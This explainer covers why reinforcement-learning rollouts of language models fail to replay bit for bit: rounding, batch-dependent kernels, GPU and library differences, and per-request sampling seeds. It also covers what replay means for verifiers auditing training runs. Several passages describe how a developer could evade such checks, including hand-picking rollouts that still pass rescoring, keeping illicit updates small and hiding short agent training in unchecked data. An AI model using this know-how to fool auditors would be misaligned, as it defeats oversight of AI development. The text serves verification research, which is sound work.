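# Why reinforcement-learning rollouts rarely replay bit for bit, and what a verifier can do about it

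## What it means to replay a rollout, and why a verifier would want to

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes answers to a set of tasks, a program scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do this after pretraining the model to predict existing text, and they use it mostly to teach reasoning, programming and software tool use. A rollout is one text that the model writes during this training, or one series of actions and tool results. To replay a rollout is to run it again from a record and compare the outcome with the record.

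Replaying a rollout is harder than it should be, because ordinary software for running language models doesn't reliably return the same output for the same input. Tiny rounding differences can change the result, and they depend on incidental things like what other work the chip was doing at the time. An engineer hunting a bug can usually live with this. It is a bigger problem for an outsider who has to judge from the replay whether a developer described the run truthfully, since an honest record and a doctored one may both fail to match.

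### One training step

A training step begins with prompts, such as mathematics problems. For each prompt x, an inference engine (the software that runs the model) generates several responses. In the notation of *From Rollouts to Recipes* (2026), it draws G responses from the policy π_θ, which is the model with weights θ, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checking program gives each response a reward of 0 or 1. The average reward over the G responses is the model's success rate on that prompt, and it changes during training because the policy changes.

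The trainer turns these rewards into a weight update. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same prompt. If three of eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. The trainer usually then divides these values by the spread of the group's rewards. Next, it calculates how to change each weight to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. An optimizer applies the changes, using running averages it keeps from earlier steps. The inference engine then loads the new weights and generates the next rollouts with them.

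Rewards can include partial credit. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the model earns credit for each part of a proof that a checker accepts. On one task, the verification rate rose from 3.1 to 68.8 percent during the run, and partial credit supplied all of the early signal. A replay therefore has to reproduce the scoring program too.

These jobs often run on different machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose rollouts came from volunteers' GPUs around the world, while trusted central machines computed the updates. Relay servers sent each new set of weights to the volunteers, who compared a checksum to make sure they had the right file. Generation and training overlapped, so a rollout could be generated with older weights than the ones it was used to update. Even when the two phases alternate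 on one pool of GPUs, a single rollout can come from more than one version of the model. In *RollVerify* (2026), rollouts unfinished at the end of the generation phase resume later under the updated weights.

### The vocabulary of inference

An inference engine handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token that could come next. The engine divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, T, and converts them into probabilities:

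p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit of token i. Take three candidates with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 they get about 67, 24 and 9 percent; at T = 0.5 the first rises to 87 percent. The logarithm of such a probability is a logprob. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. The random values come from a pseudorandom generator, which expands one starting number, the seed, into a long series that is always the same for that seed.

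The engine works in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens it already has in parallel. During decode, it generates new tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the engine keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache. Decoding a single text leaves most of a GPU idle, so engines process many requests together in a batch, which requests continually join and leave.

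GPUs run these computations as kernels, programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, so most results must be rounded. Jaghouar and colleagues ran inference in bfloat16, a 16-bit format precise to between two and three decimal digits.

### Why anyone would run it again

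The idea of checking training by repeating parts of it goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The scheme was meant for disputes between two parties who both claim to own a model, and for model owners who farm out training to machines whose operators may cheat. The prover, who did the training, saves the weights every k steps and records which data went into each step, signatures of those data, and the optimizer settings. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, performs the next k updates on the listed data, and accepts if the result is close enough to the next saved set. Jia and colleagues argue that forging this record backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as honest training.

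A verifier who doesn't want to repeat a whole run has to choose which parts to recheck. The algorithm of Jia and colleagues rechecks the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the reasoning that valid updates tend to be small and a forger's errors are easiest to see in large ones. This suits ownership disputes better than disputes about what the training contained, since forbidden data need not cause a large update, and a prover who knows the rule can keep it small. *SciCheck* (2026) instead selects segments of the run at random. The prover first publishes a hash (a short fingerprint that nobody can later fit to different files) of the saved weights. The selection then uses a random value generated only after that, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

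Random draws work well against lies that span many segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the probability that k draws miss all of them is roughly (1 − f)^k. With 1 percent of segments false, 100 draws have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and 300 draws have a 95 percent chance. If only one of a thousand segments is false, 300 draws have a 30 percent chance of finding it. These figures assume that honest segments pass and false ones fail, which may not hold when replay is inexact.

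Policy researchers have taken up the method for agreements between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls it partial workload re-execution and requires a declaration to be both faithful and unique. It is faithful if running the declared program gives the claimed results, and unique if nobody could feasibly have produced it except by running that program. Re-execution tests only faithfulness; uniqueness takes additional constraints, such as starting weights and a data order that are verifiably random. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses re-execution in compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier reruns part of it, and the center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The rerun would have to happen in a data center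 that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which the paper calls "a tall order".

Demand for checks of this kind also comes from outside diplomacy. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. An auditor could rerun part of a workload to check whether a block of GPU time went to its declared purpose.

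A developer might also declare that a run contained no training of autonomous agents, only single-answer mathematics and coding problems. Baker and colleagues list no example rules about agents, but this one would have the same form as theirs, a rule on data and code. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar, earlier proposal. It suggests using proof-of-learning to show that a developer trained only on a public trust's data. The saved weights form a chain from the first training step to the last, and each link has to follow from the declared data, so an undeclared batch of agent rollouts would break the chain.

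This argument has two gaps. First, a reinforcement-learning run starts from a pretrained model, so the chain provides no evidence about what came earlier unless the starting weights come with their own proof, as Jia and colleagues require. Second, Baker and colleagues limit their methods to large-scale use of compute. In their example, a verifier could confirm a rule for 90 percent of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily for all of it. A short period of agent training could fit into the remainder. Replay can probably put an upper limit on how much undeclared agent training took place, but it is unlikely to prove that there was none.

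### Data that the run itself produces

In pretraining, the data exist before the run, so the developer can commit to the dataset by publishing its hash, and can also commit to the data order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) has the trainer commit to the random seed in advance. Baker and colleagues consider a verifiably random data order a powerful defense because it defeats any attack that needs a carefully arranged sequence of examples.

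In reinforcement learning, the model generates the texts for step 500 using the weights after step 499, so even the developer doesn't have them in advance and can't shuffle them before training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol of Choi and colleagues therefore does not apply to such runs. Baker and colleagues agree, and suggest that a verifier might instead check that the prover did not generate the data in a way that helps an attack.

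The prompts, their order, the scoring program and the seeds can still be fixed before the run. Jaghouar and colleagues fixed the choice of prompts by having each volunteer's machine compute a seed from its own address, the training step number and the count of its submissions so far. The seed determined which problems the machine got. Anyone could repeat the calculation, so nobody could pick easy problems.

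The rollouts themselves could still be manipulated. A prover could have the model write a thousand answers to a prompt and submit the eight that push the weights in a desired direction. All eight would be genuine outputs of the right model with correct rewards. To rule this out, a verifier has to check how the texts were produced as well as what the trainer did with them.

### Three checks and their records

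Regeneration is the most literal replay. The verifier loads the weights that generated the rollout, sets the same seed, and generates the text again from the prompt. If the prover had to fix the seed beforehand, a match shows that the model had to produce that text, so the selection trick fails. Regeneration takes about as much compute as the original generation. It is also fragile, because one different token changes the input for every token after it.

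Rescoring avoids that fragility but gives up some of the evidence. The verifier feeds the recorded tokens through the model in one prefill pass and compares the logprobs at each position. A small difference at one position cannot change the text that follows, because the next position again starts from the recorded tokens. INTELLECT-2 used a similar check that compares the internal values from which the model computes its logits, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that verification was up to 100 times as fast as generation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar test, which stops outside contributors from submitting rollouts from an outdated or altered model. But rescoring shows only that the declared weights could plausibly have produced a text, so the eight hand-picked answers would pass.

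A verifier who recomputes the weight update takes the rollouts as given and checks whether the trainer's arithmetic leads from the old weights to the new ones. Proof-of-learning does this, and its successors have much lower overhead. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data batch at every update, and replays a random sample of updates. Checking 1 percent of updates caught data substitution with near certainty at the rates that would poison a model, and training took at most 1.19 times as long on a model of two billion parameters. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps evidence only at the ends of intervals of up to 2,000 steps and recomputes the steps between. Its protocol requires the model's owner to publish the dataset before training starts, which is impossible for a reinforcement-learning run.

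Neither scheme checks where a batch came from. A prover could write rollouts with some other model, or by hand, and a verifier could still reproduce the update exactly. Rollouts can also replay perfectly while the trainer secretly uses different ones. A verifier of a reinforcement-learning run therefore needs both the update check and one of the two rollout checks, and each check requires its own record.

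| Item in the record | Regeneration | Rescoring | Recomputing the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | version that wrote each token | version that wrote each token | weights before the step; weights after it are the result to match |
| Prompt and any tool results | needed | needed | needed |
| Seed | needed | not needed | only if the training code draws random numbers |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | needed | needed if the logprobs reflect them | needed if the training formula uses them |
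| Tokens of the rollout | result to match | input | input |
| Logprobs from the rollout | help to locate a mismatch | result to match | input, if the training formula uses them |
| Rewards, batch order, optimizer state | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Software versions, GPU type and number | needed for exact bits | keep differences small | needed for exact bits |

The text of the rollouts takes far less storage than the model's weights. A step with 4,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each produces 40 million tokens, or 160 megabytes at four bytes per token, while one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers takes 64 gigabytes. Developers therefore have good reason to save the weights only occasionally, and INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept just the last five versions. If the saved weights are 100 steps apart, a verifier who wants to replay a rollout from midway between two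 saves must first recompute dozens of updates to recover the weights that generated it, and any error in those updates carries over into the rollout check.

Developers already keep much of this for their own purposes. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that its reinforcement-learning records link the exact tokens, their logprobs, the policy version, the reason the rollout ended, the reward, and a mask marking which tokens count in training. Replaying an agent's rollout requires more information, because the environment the agent acts in is part of the input. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a replay record containing the simulated environment's seed and generator version, the tool versions, the sequence of actions and observations, the file changes, and the version of the program that checks the result. Its developers discard any rollout whose starting state they cannot reconstruct.

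Records like these establish what happened in a rollout, but whether a replay produces the same bits also depends on the last row of the table and on which requests shared a batch. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly, even with the same weights and inputs, and think that fairly simple measures can remove each one. These measures include recording seeds, replaying whole batches, and using integer arithmetic instead of floating-point. Su and colleagues consider bit-exact replay hard to deploy in optimized training and design for a verifier whose GPUs differ from the prover's. The disagreement is partly about who sets the conditions. States that negotiate an agreement could prescribe the software and the number format, whereas a customer who rents GPUs from a stranger mostly has to accept the existing setup.

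## Where the bits change: rounding, kernels and batch size

The forward pass, which turns a text into logits, contains no randomness. The last digits of the logits still vary between runs because the GPU rounds intermediate sums and may add the same numbers in a different order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. For example, bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

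Adding more numbers allows more possible totals, depending on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and real kernels commonly keep the running total in FP32 rather than bfloat16 (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*). FP32 is a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, enough for the earlier example to give 258 in either order. Order can still change the last bits of an FP32 result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that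 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 end in different bits in FP32.

Most such differences disappear when the kernel stores its result in bfloat16, but some remain. Suppose two orders of addition give totals that differ by one part in a million. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.4 to 0.8 percent apart, so the two totals round to different numbers about once in 4,000 to 8,000 cases. A model with eight billion parameters typically passes about 4,000 values per token from one layer to the next, so one matrix multiplication may change one of them by a fraction of a percent. The next layer then mixes that value into all of its outputs. This rough arithmetic explains how differences in the seventh digit can reach nearly every logit by the last layer.

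### Thread timing or batch size?

A common explanation for the changing order is that GPUs run thousands of threads at once. If several threads add their results to one shared total, the order depends on which finishes first. The hardware guarantees that these "atomic additions" are all counted, but not the order in which they are added. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists memory delays, cache contents, clock speed and heat among the things that shift the timing. A kernel that works this way is truly nondeterministic, since the same input on the same machine can give different bits.

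Yuan and colleagues attributed the problem partly to thread scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. It first describes an experiment that multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. Every result matched the first exactly, even though the threads ran in parallel each time. Forward-pass kernels seldom need atomic additions. Each core can sum whole rows if there are enough of them, and otherwise the kernel can split up each sum, for example by dividing 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and adding the five subtotals in a fixed order.

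The company's other experiment multiplies the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, then multiplies all 2,048 rows and compares the first row of the result. The two answers are mathematically equal, but on the GPU they differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms run up to a million and largely cancel. The kernel is deterministic, since repeating either calculation gives the same bits. However, it isn't batch-invariant, because a row's result depends on how many other rows are multiplied with it.

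An inference server's load determines its batch sizes, and the batch size determines the order of addition. The server would return the same bits if exactly the same requests arrived in exactly the same way, but a user neither sees nor controls the other requests, so the results look random. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying load is the main reason nearly all inference services give varying results, and adds that services on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem. It sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0, where the engine always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. After it switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

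Later work mostly supports this. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on GPU kernels written by language models, also describes unordered atomic additions as uncommon in modern forward passes. Cankaya looked for exceptions in Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models and found them only in some that store their weights as integers. For these models, a kernel has to convert the integers back to floating-point numbers (dequantization) as it multiplies. Qwen 3 8B, in one common integer format, gave different logprobs on repeated runs with one such kernel, whose source code contains atomic additions. With another kernel, the logprobs were identical across runs. Kimi-K2-Thinking varied for the same reason.

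However, whether a kernel is deterministic depends on how it is written as well as on the operation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic way of dividing up matrix multiplications that does combine its subtotals with atomic additions. The argument also covers only the forward pass. Training includes a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, and some widely used backward kernels for attention and normalization add atomically. Deterministic versions exist, but a trainer has to select them. Otherwise, a verifier might reproduce every rollout exactly but not the weight update.

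### How the batch reaches a request's bits

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on two cores. If there is only one row, the kernel splits it so that both cores have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. For the row 256, 1, 1, 1 in bfloat16, the first order gives 258 and the second gives 256. The number of rows in the batch can therefore change a row's sum, even though the other rows' values never enter it.

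**Matrix multiplication.** A kernel cuts the output matrix into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles makes 64 tiles, which would occupy fewer than half of the 132 cores on NVIDIA's H100. Many kernels then use split-K, which divides each sum among several cores and adds up the parts. For small batches, they may also switch to a different instruction for the tensor cores, the GPU's matrix hardware, and that instruction can add numbers in a different order. NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS, bases such choices on the shapes of the matrices. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, states that cuBLAS cannot be batch-invariant, and the models' developers wrote their own kernels. Normalization layers have a simpler version of the same problem, because a kernel may split a row's sum when there are too few rows to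 keep every core busy.

In attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones and adds up information from them, so the sums get longer as the text does. Decode leaves little to do in parallel, so kernels split the earlier tokens into parts that can be processed at the same time, for instance 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the popular kernel FlashAttention-3 sets both the number of parts and the width of its tiles based on the whole batch. A request's text can therefore be divided differently from one token to the next as other requests join or leave the batch.

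Splitting a request between prefill and decode can change how its sums are grouped, so prefilling 100 tokens and then decoding 50 can give a different grouping from prefilling all 150. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. It needs five blocks for 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones (three plus two), but four for 128 tokens processed together. Rescoring always involves this difference between prefill and decode, because the engine generates the rollout during decode and the verifier processes it in prefill.

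Other requests can also move the boundaries within prefill. Engines process long prompts in chunks and usually fill each chunk. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two prompts of 6,000 tokens each and a chunk limit of 8,192. The first chunk contains all of the first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt were 1,000 tokens shorter, the second would be cut 1,000 tokens later.

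**Prefix caching** lets the engine reuse the stored key-value cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, so it prefills only the rest. How much it can reuse depends on what is still in memory. Reinforcement learning creates many opportunities for reuse because all the responses in a GRPO group start from the same prompt and an agent's context grows a little at every turn.

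**Mixture-of-experts configuration.** In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Engines take the expert kernel's settings from a table tuned in advance, using the row whose token count is closest to the batch's. Xin and colleagues found that all 18 tuned settings for Qwen3-30B-A3B gave identical bits, but in another case two tile widths for attention gave different values for 31 of 32 logprobs. They could not tell the two cases apart by reading the source code. When differences do arise, they may affect mixture-of-experts models more than others, since a small change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert.

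**All-reduce.** When several GPUs share a layer, they add up their partial results in an operation called all-reduce. Engines choose an algorithm based on how many bytes the batch sends. One common algorithm passes partial sums around a ring, with different sections of the data starting at different GPUs. With four GPUs, one section might add the results in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the next in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, which can round differently. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes that a token's bits then depend on its position in the batch as well as on the batch size. With only two GPUs, this problem disappears because a + b and b + a round to the same value.

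In the cases above, only the number and length of the neighboring requests matter, but with some 8-bit formats their contents matter too. An engine that uses dynamic per-tensor scaling in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, divides all the values in a tensor (a block of numbers, here covering the whole batch) by a common factor before rounding them. It computes that factor from the values themselves, so one unusually large number in one request can change the rounding for the whole batch. A record of batch sizes would not be enough to reproduce such a run. Xin and colleagues say that batch-invariant FP8 inference needs separate factors for each token, or factors fixed in advance.

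### How often unmodified engines fail

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured several of these routes separately in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference engines, on a single H200 GPU. They ran the same tokens under two conditions and counted a match only if every bit of every logit agreed. The results for the engines' default modes are below.

| What changed between the two runs | vLLM, Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM, Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Gemma3-4B |
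|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 177 of 296 match | 156 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
| Chunk limit in prefill | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
| Decode versus prefill | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Empty versus filled prefix cache | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The third row is the most worrying, because a verifier who rescored an honest rollout with these engines would get identical logits at only about one position in seven with the Llama model and about one in 77 with Gemma. Exact comparison is therefore useless for rescoring on stock software. The match rates for the batch are much higher, but a rollout has thousands of positions, and regeneration has to succeed at every one.

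Xin and colleagues tested larger models, each spread over four H100s. In each of 26 cells, they ran a request at temperature 0 in a reference batch, ran it again in the same or a changed batch, and compared the bits of the first 16 output logprobs. Two cells repeat the reference batch, 14 change the other requests, four move the request to another position, and six change how much of the prompt comes from the prefix cache. Stock SGLang failed 9 of the 26 cells with Llama-3.1-70B and 5 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Stock vLLM failed 19 of the 24 applicable cells with Llama but 2 of 23 with Qwen.

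These numbers show no obvious pattern. The same Llama model looks moderately sensitive in one engine and very sensitive in the other, and eight further combinations of model, engine and GPU count failed between 8 and 16 cells each. A developer can't infer from one deployment how another will behave. The test also checks only 16 tokens of output, so a request that passes could still diverge later, when its text is longer and the attention kernel splits it differently.

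### Differences between deployments

Everything so far can happen on one machine with one set of software. A verifier usually has a different machine.

Tensor parallelism is the first obstacle. Engines split some of a layer's weight matrices so that each GPU computes different outputs, which is harmless because every sum stays on one GPU. They split other matrices so that each GPU computes part of every sum, and all-reduce combines the subtotals. Two GPUs produce two subtotals and four produce four, so the order of addition changes with the number of GPUs, even if every kernel is deterministic and batch-invariant. Zhang and colleagues ran the same mathematics prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs each time. In reinforcement learning, the mismatch often exists within a single run, since the inference engine typically splits each layer over several GPUs and the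 trainer often doesn't. Pipeline parallelism, which puts whole layers on different GPUs, doesn't change the bits. Cankaya confirmed this with a Mistral model on one, two and four A100s.

The GPU model affects the bits because libraries select different kernels for different chips and because the chips themselves do arithmetic differently. Cooper and colleagues multiplied identical FP32 inputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100 through cuBLAS, using seven matrix shapes. No shape gave the same bits on all three chips, but some pairs of chips agreed on some shapes, apparently because cuBLAS used the same kernel on both. Where two chips disagreed, 88 to 99 percent of the outputs differed, though by at most five millionths of the output's scale.

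Tensor cores add several products at once and cut off the lowest digits in a way that NVIDIA doesn't document and that varies between chip generations. The chips also approximate functions such as exponentials with built-in tables. This behavior is consistent, though, and Cankaya reproduced the results of several GPU models bit for bit in software. Individual cards of the same model are not a problem, and A100s rented from two providers gave identical results.

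Some software autotunes, meaning it times candidate kernels on the local chip and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on their three GPUs, it picked the same settings on all three for only three of nine shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the settings for one of the nine shapes, because measurement noise determined which of the nearly equal candidates measured fastest. Restarting the server could therefore change the bits even if nothing else changed.

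The effects of changing library versions are less predictable. Cankaya compared A100s running versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and found no difference. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the model's internal values shifted by 1 to 5 percent because the newer cuBLAS selected different kernels. A verifier can tell which updates are harmless only by testing them or reading the release notes closely.

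The number format determines how much any of these changes affects the output. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The 12 answers diverged at some point on more than 90 percent of the problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. However, FP32 roughly doubles memory use and inference time, and it still doesn't make the logits identical. Unless the programmer disables TF32, recent NVIDIA GPUs also often use it for nominally FP32 multiplications, which rounds the inputs to about the precision of a 16-bit number.

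Some mismatches come from a changed prompt rather than from numerical differences. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so experiments that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. This alone produced apparent hardware differences on up to 37.6 percent of prompts in their tests. Recording the exact input tokens, rather than the template and the user's text, avoids this mistake.

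### Identical bits under fixed conditions

Cankaya's experiments suggest that exact repetition is possible despite these many causes of variation. He ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common software library, on rented NVIDIA GPUs without turning on any settings meant to enforce determinism. His prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. In the decode comparisons he fed every run the same recorded tokens, so that one changed token couldn't affect the rest. Then he compared logprobs and, where the software exposed them, the model's internal values.

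Repeated runs matched in every bit when the GPU model, software versions, weight format and its kernel, degree of tensor parallelism and batch size all stayed fixed. The only exceptions were runs using the integer kernels with atomic additions. Runs also matched for mixture-of-experts models with contexts of around 120,000 tokens. Changing the text of the other requests in the batch, while keeping their number and length the same, never affected the result.

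Changing the batch size usually changed the bits, but in prefill the differences shrank as the prompts grew and disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. Cankaya attributes this to the kernel treating batch size times prompt length as a single dimension. Once that number is large enough to fill the GPU, the library always divides the work the same way. LMSYS's tests may show the same effect. Over 50 trials, Qwen3-8B gave 10 to 18 different outputs when its prompts shared their first 2,048 tokens, and only one or two when they shared their first 4,097. But the longer prompts may just have had more predictable continuations.

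During decode, however, the choice of kernel depends only on the batch size. Some neighboring sizes, such as four and five, gave identical bits because the library handled them the same way, but these groups became rarer as the text got longer. Rollouts consist almost entirely of decoded tokens, many thousands of them for reasoning models, so batch size usually matters in reinforcement learning.

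Cankaya also ranks the causes roughly by the size of the differences they produce. Number format and precision come first, then the choice of attention kernel, then the GPU model. Prefill versus decode, batch size and tensor parallelism come last. The effects of separate causes approximately add together.

Thinking Machines Lab puts batch size first because it asked why a service gives different answers from one hour to the next, and within one deployment almost nothing else changes. Cankaya measured how large each effect is when it occurs, so the two rankings don't conflict. The ranking by size is more useful to a verifier who compares results within a tolerance, because a different number format can change the results far more than a different batch. For a verifier who wants exact bits, even the smallest effect matters, and the difficulty is knowing the conditions of the run. The prover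 can declare the format, software and GPU model once, since they stay the same for a whole run, but the batch size can change with every token.

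## How random tokens are drawn, and what fixing the seed achieves

Identical logits guarantee identical text only at temperature 0. Developers generate rollouts at higher temperatures because training depends on varied answers. If GRPO sampled eight answers to a prompt at temperature 0 from a deterministic engine, all eight would be the same, every reward would equal the group's average, and the prompt would contribute nothing to training. A replay therefore has to reproduce the random values used to pick tokens as well as the logits.

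### Choosing a token by adding noise

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the Gumbel-max method, which most modern inference engines use for sampling. The engine starts with a logit ℓ_i for every token i in the vocabulary. For each token it also generates a separate noise value g_i, by taking a uniform random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computing g_i = −log(−log u_i). It then multiplies the noise by the temperature T, adds it to the logit, and picks the token with the largest total:

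chosen token = argmax_i (ℓ_i + T · g_i).

Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1, and their noise values are 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.4, so the engine picks the second token even though the first has the largest logit.

The double logarithm makes each token win with exactly the probability p_i that the model gives it. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) proves this for an equivalent form that vLLM uses. The engine draws a value q_i for each token from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and picks the token with the largest p_i / q_i, which is also the one with the smallest q_i / p_i. The ratio q_i / p_i behaves like a random waiting time with rate p_i. When several waiting times are independent, the chance that a given one ends first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The probabilities sum to 1, so token i wins with probability p_i. Taking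 logarithms turns p_i / q_i into log p_i − log q_i, and −log q_i is Gumbel noise, so the two forms always choose the same token.

Hugging Face Transformers uses an older method, inverse-transform sampling. It lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws one uniform number, and picks the token whose segment contains it. With probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, a draw of 0.8 gives the second token, whose segment runs from 0.67 to 0.91. A rounding difference in one probability moves the boundaries of the segments after it and can switch the choice to a neighbor in vocabulary order, which may be an unrelated word.

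Both methods pick tokens with the same probabilities but produce different texts from the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues had to copy vLLM's sampling procedure into Hugging Face before they could compare the two.

### A seed for every request

Suppose an engine has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and uses one random generator for all its requests. At each decoding step, the first request in the batch takes the next 100,000 values, and the second takes the 100,000 after those. When the first request finishes, the second moves up and takes values that would otherwise have gone to the first. The server's load determines when requests join and leave, so restarting the generator from the same seed does not give a request the same noise, even if every logit matches. LMSYS replaced PyTorch's standard sampling function in SGLang because that function's results vary with batching.

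The remedy is to give each request its own seed and make the noise depend only on that seed, the token's position in the output and its number in the vocabulary. In vLLM, each seeded request has its own generator, which advances as the request produces tokens. Zhao and colleagues likewise attach the generator's state to the request and not to its slot in the batch, so the generator does not advance when another request leaves the batch or an empty slot is added as padding. SGLang computes its noise with a seeded hash function, which can produce the noise for position 500 without going through the first 499. This helps a verifier who wants to check only part of a long rollout.

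Seeds of this kind work well in practice. Liu and Han rebuilt vLLM's noise from the seed alone to replay texts by two small models, allowing one correction for each text that went off track. They recovered 98 percent of the tokens. Among tokens that were not the model's first choice, which are a harder test, they recovered at least 97 percent with the right seed and only 4 percent with a wrong one.

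An SGLang request can specify a seed in its sampling_seed field. For algorithms such as GRPO, which need several different answers to one prompt, the documentation recommends sending a separate request with its own seed for each answer. The example code in SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* generates five answers using seeds 42 to 46. Each seed gives a different answer, and reusing a seed gives the same answer again. According to SGLang's current documentation, a seed takes effect even when deterministic mode is off. That mode adds batch-invariant kernels and a default seed of 42 for requests that don't specify one.

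The default is risky for training. Liu and Han report that SGLang's deterministic mode uses a single seed for all the answers to a request, so a developer who asks for eight answers in one request would presumably get eight identical answers. vLLM shifts the seed between the answers to one request, but separate requests with the same seed still get the same noise.

Sharing noise across different prompts can make their outputs more alike, because a token with very favorable noise at position 3 tends to be chosen there in every text where it is at all plausible. With five of the models that Liu and Han tested, 6 to 9 percent of the texts generated under a shared seed began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3 percent when each request had its own seed.

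Training can amplify these coincidences. Liu and Han repeatedly fine-tuned a 1.6-billion-parameter model on its own texts and measured what fraction of the four-word sequences were unique. When every request in every generation used the same seed, the fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It stayed at 0.95 or higher when the shared seed changed each generation or when every request had its own. They used ordinary fine-tuning without rewards, and the effect did not appear at temperature 0.7, so reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable. Still, varying the seed across prompts, answers and training steps adds almost no overhead.

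### The same noise with different logits

A seed fixes the noise but not the logits. Suppose that at T = 1 two tokens are nearly tied:

| | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2.00 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| Token B, original run | 1.98 | 0.32 | 2.30 |
| Token B, replay | 2.00 | 0.32 | 2.32 |

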